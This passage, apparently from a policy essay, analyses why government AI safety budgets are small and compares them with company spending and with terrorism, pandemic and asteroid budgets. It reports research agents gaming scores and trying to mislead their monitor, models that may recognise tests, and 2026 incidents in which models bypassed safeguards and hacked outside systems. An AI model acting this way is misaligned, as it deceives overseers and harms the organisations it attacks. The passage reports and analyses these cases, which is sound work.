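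These rejections suggest that the field could still use more money, but they don't support spending 1% of GDP. Funding all 800 applications at the average grant would have cost about £360 million, or 1.2% of the £30 billion that 1% of British GDP would provide. More people would apply if more money were available, and AISI's limit of £1 million per grant discouraged larger proposals. Even so, the applications support a budget of tens or hundreds of millions of pounds, not tens of billions.

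In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* later said it was expected to open in summer 2026. By August, AISI was saying that it was unlikely to run a similar programme this year, although it still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, which makes the change hard to interpret. A shortage of money would suggest that good projects are going unfunded, while a shortage of staff to choose and supervise projects would suggest that absorptive capacity is the limit.

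### What the institutes have achieved

AISI's most visible results are the vulnerabilities it has found in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer reports that AISI routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss. Developers who learn of a weakness before release can fix it before criminals find it. The Alignment Project's 60 grants are too recent to have comparable results.

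Estimating how much a repaired flaw reduces catastrophic risk requires judging whether the developer or another tester would have found the flaw anyway, whether an attacker would have used it, and whether the attack could have grown into a catastrophe. The repair may also help only briefly, because the developer will soon replace the model with one with different flaws. An institute that finds ten flaws might have found most of those that mattered or a small fraction of them.

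Disaster records can't show whether more spending would reduce the risk either. Healy and Malhotra could compare spending on preparedness with later storm damage because storms are frequent. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were 1% a decade and an institute halved it, about 6,000 years would have to pass without a catastrophe before that record was 20 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

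Institutes could still measure intermediate results, such as how serious each flaw was, how long experts took to find it and whether the developer changed the model. These figures would show whether a second team of testers finds as much as the first, which is close to what a budget committee needs to know.

### Research by AI systems

A shortage of skilled people matters less if AI systems can do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, which employs some of the team. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour for which benchmarks already exist, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal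 instead of doing what the user wants).

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small open-weight model. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

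For each failure, the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method improved on the untrained model on that benchmark in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the misbehaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations the team used as another check.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for dividing the work, with agents searching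 widely and people refining what the agents find.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 2.5 million agent-hours or about 67,000 hours of human work, the equivalent of about 32 people working full time for a year. The $4 excludes the graphics processors, so the real difference is smaller, but a government that can't hire another hundred specialists could still pay for a good deal of this kind of research.

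In a second experiment, the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and had Sonnet 5 create training data to correct all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a simulated audit, against 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

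The team also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its plans. None of these became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the tests.

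Most of the savings came from quick, automatic scoring, which much of AI safety doesn't allow. The dangerous behaviour may have no benchmark, or may appear only when a system works alone for days, which makes each experiment far longer. When the agents trained against a single benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Good tests would therefore become scarcer as research became cheaper, and AISI and CAISI already build them.

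Automation could also make matters worse for problems that lack reliable tests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks whose results are hard to check. AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. A developer might then release a dangerous system, believing it was safe. More spending on such research would produce more papers but might also increase the risk.

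For failures that researchers can already measure, the study weakens the argument that the field can't absorb much more money. It gives much less reason to think that another billion dollars would help with the problems most likely to cause extinction. Cheaper research also doesn't necessarily justify a larger budget, since the same improvement in safety now costs less.

### Lives that the money could save elsewhere

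Spending that reduces AI risk may still be a poor choice if the money would save more people elsewhere. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, so they could save around 117 people with the average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 (about $585,000). If all lives count equally, the grant would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 14 in a billion to do as well.

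A British official who counts only British lives, at HSE's value, would require the same grant to lower the risk by about 3 in a billion. The charitable standard requires a reduction only about five times as large, even though HSE's value is nearly 600 times what it costs a charity to save a life. The difference is smaller because a donor who cares about people abroad also counts the protection AI research would give them.

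The usual reply to the objection that the money could do more good elsewhere is that governments are concerned with their own citizens' safety. That is a reason an official might approve the spending, and if Congress refused CAISI another $10 million, it would be unlikely to send the money to a malaria charity. But it doesn't follow that the spending does the most good.

Officials who count only benefits to their own citizens still have to compare AI safety with other ways of protecting them. If Chevalier's estimate is right and Congress could buy more protection at the price it paid for asteroid defence, $10 million would save about 13 American lives. To match that with the same money, CAISI would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 39 in a billion, rather than 3 in a billion. That is still only 1 part in 256,000 of a 1% risk. A programme costing $310 billion a year would be harder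 to justify, because any money it took from flood defences that return $15 for every dollar would have to return at least as much. However, such projects could absorb only a small part of the $310 billion.

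## The case that public budgets are the wrong thing to count

Suppose a power company owns the dam above the town, and the law requires it to repair the gates and thicken the wall. The company pays $15 million for this work, and the town pays only $50,000 for an inspector. The work worth doing still costs 300 times what the town spends, but the town has no reason to spend more, because the company has already paid for it.

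On this view, it is a mistake to compare CAISI's budget with 1% of GDP, because Jones's percentage includes private costs. His point of comparison is the output lost during Covid, hardly any of which appeared in a public health agency's budget. A fair comparison would add charitable grants, companies' own safety work, the cost of obeying safety laws and the output lost to delays.

Private spending counts towards some benchmarks but not others. Jones starts from the risk if nobody spends anything, so money that companies already spend counts towards his 1%. Shulman and Thornley price measures that would add to what people already do, so existing company spending doesn't count towards their $1 billion a year for AI.

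### What AI companies spend on safety

Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock market listing gives total operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the prospectus doesn't give the amount spent on safety research and says the returns on that research are unclear.

The best available substitute is the share of computing power that goes to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI.

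Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. If that share holds at Anthropic and all of it is research, the company spends about $13 billion a year on research computing and 6% of that, or about $780 million, on safety. If all its computing were research, the safety figure would be about $1.1 billion.

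Both sums are several times what all governments together spend by the narrow count, and the lower one is 78 times CAISI's appropriation. Applying the same shares to Anthropic's $7.33 billion of computing in 2025 gives about $320 million. The estimate has more than doubled because the company bought more computing. Since the calculation holds safety's share fixed, it can't show whether that share rose.

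These figures are weak because they extrapolate from one week to a year and rely on Anthropic's own classification of the work. When computing helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers the safety share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. Press reports also disagree on what the share covers. Soni describes it as safety work, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as safety monitoring, which is much narrower. Some of the work may also be ordinary quality control that paying customers would demand anyway.

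The only total available for OpenAI is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which put the company's research computing at around $5 billion in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training of released models. At Anthropic's 6%, OpenAI's safety share would be $300 million, but nothing shows that OpenAI divides its computing the same way.

The effort looks smaller when measured by staff. Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* says the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. If each costs $1 million a year, a deliberately high guess, the total is $373 million. The count doesn't clearly define safety work, and it leaves out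 engineers who spend only part of their time on it.

### The cost of obeying the law

The EU AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois impose various duties to test, report or accept audits. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that, under its proposal for the Act, a company supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. But "high-risk" there means uses such as screening job applicants. The estimate excludes the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most here, because legislators added them later.

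Penalties give a rough idea of how much a company would pay to comply if it cared only about money. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. For Anthropic, with 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, the maximum would be about $138 million. A company might pay more than this to protect its reputation or keep selling in Europe.

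The extra cost is probably modest, because the largest developers already do much of what the laws require. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators and finds that five published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If each of the nine employed 400 compliance staff at $500,000 per person, the total would be $1.8 billion a year. These assumptions are generous, and some of the money would pay for tests already counted in the estimates of company safety work.

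### What a delay costs

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic disclosed in its public prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

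A pause is cheap if it only leaves computers idle. Two weeks of OpenAI's 2024 research computing would cost about $190 million. The cost must be higher now, though a company can move idle chips to other work.

Lost sales could cost more. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus. If a two-week delay had pushed all of that growth back by two weeks, revenue would have been about 5.5% lower at any given time, or $3.7 billion a year. Society would lose much less than the company, because many customers would buy from a rival.

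Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to American growth. Delaying the whole industry by two weeks would then leave GDP about 0.04% lower, or $12 billion a year for as long as the extra growth lasted. A one-year delay would cost 1% of GDP, as much as Jones's lower figure, without any public spending. Growiec and Prettner assume in their main scenario that transformative AI would raise growth to 30% a year. At that rate, even a two-week delay would cost about 1% of GDP.

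A deliberate slowdown is the only item on this list that could close the gap by itself. The pauses in 2026 were far too small to do so, since each covered only part of one company's work.

The cost of a delay also doesn't measure how much the delay improves safety. In Gan's model, slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it lengthens the period in which people live with dangerous AI systems that nobody fully controls. A company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose a great deal while barely reducing the risk.

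### Charitable grants

Philanthropy paid for much of the early research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned about $40 million in technical safety grants for one 2025 funding round. The forum post that claimed a thousandfold gap put all spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. If the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly right, that total must leave out most of the companies' own research.

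Much larger gifts may follow. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but it hasn't said how it will divide the money or how quickly it will spend it. Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity, and at the $2 trillion valuation the company may seek, every 1% of its shares would be worth $20 billion. This money shouldn't be counted until somebody spends it on safety. Charities that depend on AI shares may also hesitate to fund work that would slow AI companies down.

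### Making the companies pay

There is also a principled argument for a small public budget. If taxpayers pay to control a danger that a company creates, the company's products look cheaper than they are, and it has less reason to choose a safer design. If the company pays, it includes the cost of safety in its prices and plans. The state then needs only enough money to write and enforce the rules.

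Jones has some sympathy with this. He writes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no say in them, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing bill would raise about $180 million a year, or 18 times what CAISI gets.

A company can free up computing for safety by serving its customers less or by slowing its research on stronger models. Gan compares the two by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose. In the main scenario, slowing the research removes more danger per unit once research uses more than about 64% of computing. According to the accounts Gan cites, one developer is above that level, which suggests that it should make room for safety work by slowing its research.

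Drug regulation already works much like this. Companies pay for the clinical trials, and an American firm also pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million to review a new drug. Such fees cover nearly half of the agency's budget. In aviation, manufacturers pay for test flights, and the Federal Aviation Administration lets their employees do much of the certification work.

But neither regulator is small. The FDA spends about $7 billion a year on food, drugs and medical devices, which is 700 times CAISI's appropriation. Its drug programme costs roughly 2% of what drug companies spend on research, while CAISI's $10 million is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic alone spends on computing for research. A drug firm can't sell a new product without the FDA's approval, but an AI company can ignore CAISI. So the comparison supports making companies pay for testing, but it also suggests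 that the United States lacks both the strict rules and the well-funded regulator needed to make this work for AI.

Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies too heavily on the firms it oversees. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in which 346 people died. Government experts have to know enough to tell when a company's evidence is incomplete. This is harder with AI because a model may recognise when somebody is testing it, as Anthropic warns its investors.

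### Why companies would still spend too little

A company has no financial reason to protect people as much as they would pay to be protected. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, a 1% risk of extinction would cost its shareholders $20 billion in expected losses. By simple multiplication, the same risk costs Americans $34 trillion, or 1,700 times as much. The company's owners and managers also want to stay alive, but its accounts don't include the value of other people's lives. Courts could not correct this by making a company pay damages afterwards, because nobody would be left to sue.

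Competition makes matters worse. According to the draft prospectus, safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and new models bring in the revenue. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The leading companies say they would support a slowdown only if their rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time.

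The institute has itself campaigned for a pause, which is a reason to treat its grades with some care, although seven outside experts awarded them. Their highest grade for preparing against extinction was a D+. The weakened pledges are easier to verify than the grades, and they are what we would expect from companies that pay the full cost of caution but share its benefits with everyone.

### A total for everything

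Even a generous count of private effort, totaled in the table, may fall far short of 1% of GDP. Most of the high figures rely on the assumption that little-known costs are much larger than the evidence shows.

| Item | Low, $ billion a year | High, $ billion a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | 0.2 | 0.4 | 373 people at $500,000 or $1 million each |
| Company computing for safety | 0.8 | 10 | Anthropic alone, or nine companies at $1.1 billion each |
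| Compliance | 0.1 | 2 | Assumed allowance |
| Delays | 0.2 | 12 | Two weeks of idle computers, or two weeks' delay to the whole industry |
| Charitable grants | 0.1 | 1 | Assumed allowance |
| Governments, broad count | 0.15 | 0.4 | Worldwide |
| Total | 1.6 | 26 | |

One percent of American GDP is between 12 and 200 times this total, compared with 31,000 times for CAISI alone, so the thousandfold claim fails once private effort is counted. The shortfall in dollars barely changes, though. Even the high total is $284 billion short of 1% of American GDP, although it includes spending from around the world.

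The high total is also fragile, because nearly half of it comes from a two-week delay to the whole industry that didn't happen. Without that delay, the total falls to $14 billion, and 1% of GDP is 22 times as much. To close the gap with delays alone, the industry would have to lose about 50 weeks of progress.

A lower benchmark changes the answer. Jones's rough estimate, counting ten years of cost, is $56 billion a year, which is only about twice the high total but 36 times the low one. His corrected baseline puts the best amount at zero when the risk is 1%, and by that benchmark companies are already spending too much.

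### Public money that speeds AI up

A count of society's whole effort on AI safety should also subtract government spending that works against it, such as funding for AI development. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, plans to put £1,584 million into AI research and companies between 2026/27 and 2029/30. AISI's existing plan for the same four years is £240 million, so Britain plans to spend 6.6 times as much on developing and applying AI as on its safety institute. The new money in the 2026 Budget would lower that ratio to 4.4.

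The difference grows over time, as UKRI's AI funding rises from £244 million in the first year to £524 million in the last while AISI's funding stays flat under its existing plan. These figures exclude another £750 million for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh, which will serve many sciences besides AI.

The contrast is sharper in the United States. The White House has pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, which will come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Kovac doesn't give a period for the spending, but even spread over five years, it would be 100 times CAISI's appropriation each year.

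Not all of this spending makes AI more dangerous. A grant for using AI to find new materials does little to help anyone build a system that escapes human control, and some of UKRI's projects may make AI more reliable. The public money is also small compared with private investment. The whole $5 billion is less than Anthropic spent on computing in six months, so cancelling the programme would hardly slow the leading companies.

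## Evidence that separates the explanations

Each explanation for small AI safety budgets also predicts how governments treat other dangers, and how they respond when AI systems cause harm.

If politics is the cause, we would expect budgets to rise after disasters that voters remember and fall as the memory fades. We would also expect governments to overspend on some frightening dangers and neglect others that experts can measure and reduce.

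If doubt about the risk estimates explains low AI safety budgets, we would expect governments to spend more freely on risks for which they have good figures. We would also expect budgets to rise when new evidence makes a danger look more likely, even if few voters notice.

If low returns are the cause, spending should depend on whether there is something useful to buy. A government might leave a large, well-measured danger alone because nobody knows how to reduce it, then spend heavily once somebody finds a way.

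If public budgets are the wrong thing to count, we would expect them to be small for dangers that companies create and pay to control, and larger for dangers that no company creates, such as asteroids.

### Counter-terrorism after 2001

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, estimate that the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counter-terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about $75 billion a year more a decade later. To judge the increase, they work out how many attacks would have to happen each year, without any security measures, for the extra money to break even:

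attacks per year = yearly cost / (share of the risk removed × loss per attack)

They assume the extra money removes half of the risk. They put the cost of an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people and disrupted the city for days, at about $500 million. The $75 billion then breaks even at 300 such attacks a year, or nearly one a day. It also breaks even at three attacks on the scale of 11 September every four years.

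The record is far below either threshold. In the twelve years after 2001, 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States came to light, and the attackers killed 19 people. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, cites Mueller and Stewart's estimate that an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about 1 in 3.5 million a year. At today's population, that is about 98 deaths a year, worth roughly $1 billion at $10 million a life. The attacks of 11 September cost about ten times the value of the lives lost, mainly because of the damage to the economy. If every attack did damage in that proportion, the total would be $10 billion a year, still less than a seventh of the extra spending.

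The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) reaches a similar result with a higher value of life, $15 million, from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. At that value, the government's counterterrorism spending in 2016, $72 billion, would have had to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to be justified. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year since 2001.

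The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed damage. Mueller and Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) gave a threshold of 1,667 attacks like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010 per year. Their 2014 article assumes $500 million in damage from that kind of attack and gives a threshold of 300 a year. If the damage is $100 million per attack, the 2014 method gives 1,500 a year.

The low death toll might also mean the security measures worked. Mueller and Stewart doubt that they prevented hundreds of large attacks, since few of the known plotters seemed able to cause $500 million of damage. They also doubt that officials are hiding major successes. When the journalist Dana Priest asked agencies for even general descriptions of secret plots they had foiled, they gave her none.

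The risk of nuclear terrorism is a better argument for counter-terrorism spending. A nuclear bomb in central New York could cost $5 trillion, so the $75 billion would break even if such an attack would otherwise happen about once every 33 years. Mueller and Stewart consider it very unlikely, but its probability can't be estimated from past attacks because there have been none. The case for AI safety spending has the same weakness, because it also depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

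In 2010 a National Research Council committee found that the Department of Homeland Security had no adequate method for analysing terrorism risk, though it described the department's methods for natural disasters as close to the state of the art. Counter-terrorism spending had already risen by tens of billions of dollars. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Measures to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2026), American regulations require systematic analysis of this spending, but researchers have done little of it. The lack of a reliable risk estimate may be a good reason to keep CAISI's budget small, but the terrorism case suggests that governments rarely limit spending for that reason.

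Low returns didn't stop the spending either. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget, yet Mueller and Stewart find that these measures reduce the risk barely more than the alternatives do. The FBI's budget is much easier to defend. If the FBI's work removes 90% of the risk, the budget breaks even at one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years.

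The overspending looks worse when private costs are included. Businesses paid about $10 billion a year for extra security, and indirect costs, such as time spent in airport queues, came to nearly $50 billion more.

### Pandemics and asteroids

Covid killed more than 400 times as many Americans as the 11 September attacks. A 2021 study led by Marco Marani used four centuries of epidemic records to estimate that the chance of another pandemic with a similar impact is about 2% a year. If such a pandemic would cost $16 trillion, the figure Shulman and Thornley use, the expected loss is $320 billion a year, and their pandemic measures would pay for themselves if they cut the risk by a tenth.

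The main federal preparedness programmes, which cover stockpiles, vaccine and drug development, and grants to hospitals and health departments, received roughly $3 billion in the fiscal 2020 budget, which Congress passed just before the pandemic. They received roughly $4 billion in fiscal 2023, and inflation accounts for more than half of the increase. These figures leave out basic medical research and ordinary public health work, but adding only part of that spending would not bring the total to the roughly $30 billion that Shulman and Thornley can justify. Congress never provided the $88.2 billion in President Biden's five-year pandemic plan.

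The US government provided about $4.6 trillion for Covid relief and recovery. This matches the pattern Healy and Malhotra found for storms and floods, where voters rewarded relief and ignored preparedness.

An older programme shows how funding can fall as memories of a crisis fade. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress greatly expanded grants that helped state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. The grants reached about $940 million a year, then fell to about $675 million by 2020, roughly half their earlier value after inflation.

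Asteroids pose a much smaller danger, but scientists can measure it much better. Chevalier's estimate of the risk implies about 820 expected American deaths a year, a loss valued at about $8 billion. If current protection, which costs about $300 million a year, halves that risk, removing the other half would be worth up to $4 billion a year. It is less clear whether further spending would be as worthwhile, because astronomers have already found nearly all of the largest nearby asteroids and the rest are harder to find.

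NASA's budget for finding nearby asteroids grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014 without an asteroid disaster to prompt it. A meteor that injured some 1,500 people in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 may have helped, but the budget had already reached about $20 million in 2012. Governments can evidently pay for protection against a kind of disaster that has not happened in living memory, at least when the protection costs tens of millions of dollars and engineers can specify what to build.

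| Danger | Estimated risk | US public spending a year | Compared with what the method justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | About 98 deaths a year | About $100 billion around 2010 | Far above |
| Pandemics | 2% yearly chance of another Covid | About $4 billion on preparedness in 2023 | Far below |
| Asteroids | 2.4-in-a-million yearly chance of a strike fatal to much of the country | About $300 million | Worth its cost, and probably below |
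| Advanced AI | From 0.03% by 2050 to 10% or more | Up to $10 million for CAISI | Below on most estimates, but the amount is disputed |

A recent disaster isn't enough to produce a large budget, since Covid barely changed spending on preparedness. A measurable risk isn't enough either, because the danger with the weakest official analysis received by far the most money. Governments have clear things to buy against all three older dangers, such as guards, vaccines and telescopes. That may help explain why each has a budget, but not why the budgets differ so much.

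Of the three cases, only terrorism has a human enemy, and a promise to defeat people planning another attack may be easier to campaign on than a promise to stockpile masks. But three cases are too few to rule out other causes. The country already had large police, military and intelligence agencies that could spend new money quickly after 2001, and pandemic measures became politically divisive in a way that airport security didn't. Mueller and Stewart also argue that voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism, so politicians may have spent more than the public would have demanded.

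### The incidents and budgets of 2026

This year provides a different test, because AI systems began to cause public trouble while governments were setting their budgets.

| 2026 | Incidents and disclosures | Budget decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Congress gives CAISI up to $10 million |
| By the end of June | Anthropic's models break into outside organisations during tests, unknown to the public | The US administration requests $27 million for CAISI, and a House committee approves $20 million a year |
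| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose break-ins by their models | |
| September | News emerges that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website | |
| October | Flaws in PHP lead governments and companies to shut down websites | Britain announces £479 million for AI security |
| November | | A Senate summary gives no separate figure for CAISI |

The July disclosures began with an attack on Hugging Face that involved about 700 agents. OpenAI announced that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked the company, and Kratsios appeared before the House science committee the next day. In August, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how an evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

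According to The Straits Times, it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. In the PHP emergency in October, by contrast, no agent had escaped. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that OpenAI's technology found the flaws and that the company worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to contain the damage. Thirty-two British government services still went offline for a time.

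In the United States, the proposals for more money came before these disclosures. The administration had already asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget, and Roll Call reported the House committee's vote in June, so these can't be responses to the attack on Hugging Face. FedScoop reports that after OpenAI's announcement, Obernolte told Kratsios that CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year and that the attack showed how urgent its work is. He had already proposed that sum in June, so the disclosure gave him a new argument for the money but didn't change the amount. His bill still provides $20 million.

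British plans changed more. In 2025, Civil Service World reported a plan that kept AISI's budget roughly level. In October 2026, the government added £120 million for AISI and £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit, which responds to rogue agents, a job that hardly existed before this year.

The PHP emergency probably didn't determine these sums, since the Treasury announced most of them only two days later. Some of the projects predated the emergency. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the National Cyber Security Centre first announced the National Cyber Shield in May, before the July disclosures.

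### Fresh evidence, public attention or new things to buy

The size of Britain's increase is consistent with a sensible response to new evidence. The official who gives 90% weight to the superforecasters and 10% to the experts puts the risk of extinction by 2050 at about 0.14%. If incidents like this year's are three times as likely when the experts are right, the official should now give the experts 25% weight, which roughly doubles the estimated risk to about 0.3%. If Britain spreads the new money over three years, its yearly spending on AISI and the agent unit will also nearly double, from £60 million to about £113 million. The inputs are invented, so the match proves little, but panic isn't needed to explain an increase of this size.

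HM Treasury gave other reasons. It said Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, businesses and public services could withstand the threats. It also said security would give investors the confidence to build in Britain and help businesses adopt the technology. When it announced the package, it published no estimate of the risk or of how much the money would reduce it.

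About two-thirds of the £479 million goes to cyber defence and biosecurity. Every explanation except the one about private spending easily accounts for this. Voters recognise these threats because they have lived through Covid and cyberattacks are common, officials have better evidence about them, and both fields have projects that ministers can fund immediately.

The spending details are some evidence against public attention being the only cause. Biosecurity gets £165 million, slightly more than cyber defence, although this year's well-known incidents all involved computers. The Chancellor, John Healey, spoke of working people's concerns about AI, and widespread fears about jobs were in the news, but the plan to study AI's effects on work gets only £10 million a year. The biosecurity laboratory was attractive to fund because it had a clear purpose, scientific partners and promised credits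 from OpenAI and Anthropic.

AISI also gave ministers an easy way to spend money on testing, because it already had staff, access to unreleased models and a record of finding flaws. Without it, the same incidents might have led Britain to set up a review or a new committee, and the money would have come later.

### Why the two countries responded differently

Both governments learned of the same incidents, so new evidence about the risk can't by itself explain why only Britain has provided new money. The budget process explains part of the difference. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can expect to pass its Budget, and this one came at a convenient time. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president have to agree, and they haven't yet passed a full-year budget for fiscal 2027, so an increase may still come.

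CAISI was also in a worse position to receive a funding increase. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reports that the centre has lost staff and that officials recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its assessments. A legislator who worries about returns has good reason to hesitate before giving the office more money, although the administration itself caused much of the damage.

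The administration has relied on the companies to police themselves. AP reports that in September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. OpenAI and Anthropic also promote outside evaluators, whose access they can limit or end. This arrangement is a little like making companies pay for the safety of their own products, but it lacks the independent checks that make that approach work in other industries. Carmakers, as AP points out, pay to build safer vehicles, but a federal agency crash-tests the cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

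OpenAI, the most prominent company involved, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Some people told AP that moving the centre closer to the president might bring it more funding.

National interests differ too. Trump has made American dominance in AI a priority. The leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, and Britain depends on systems that other countries build. HM Treasury presented its package partly as a way to reduce that dependence. AISI's work also has few political opponents in Britain. According to LBC, opposition critics called the AI package a "shopping list of projects", but the Conservative spokesman on AI, Ben Spencer, wanted AISI to keep its leading position and called for stronger cyber security and biosecurity.

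Washington still spends more readily on dangers that involve a foreign enemy. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would provide $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project, 940 times CAISI's appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), the draft bill that covers CAISI's parent department, sets aside at least $16.4 million for enforcing trade duties on Chinese goods, more than CAISI's whole budget. Lau and colleagues report that in November, members of both parties sought tighter controls on chip exports after allegations of Chinese espionage involving a major Nvidia customer.

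These comparisons fit the pattern from terrorism, but they don't prove that a foreign enemy explains the spending, because missile defence and trade enforcement also have established agencies, companies that profit from them and decades of support in Congress.

### Where the evidence cannot choose

Some of the most striking facts fit several explanations equally well. For example, all the explanations predict a small government AI safety budget before 2026, since voters weren't asking for more, forecasters disagreed, few projects had proven results, and the companies were already paying for some of the work.

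The British increase is just as ambiguous. An incident that frightens voters also gives officials new evidence and may reveal a job that nobody was doing, such as responding to rogue agents. A single Budget announced after several months of incidents can't show which of these mattered most. Spending on the other dangers provides stronger evidence, since counter-terrorism shows that governments will spend heavily without reliable estimates or good returns. But that finding about governments in general doesn't rule out that Congress has judged CAISI more carefully.

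### Observations that would decide

Britain could publish the Green Book appraisal behind AISI's new budget. If officials considered an institute costing £1 billion a year and rejected it because they couldn't find enough staff or projects, absorptive capacity was the limit. If they rejected it because they couldn't put a figure on the danger, doubt about the estimates mattered. Or they might have rejected it because they thought companies should pay. If they never considered a larger institute, habit or politics is the more likely explanation.

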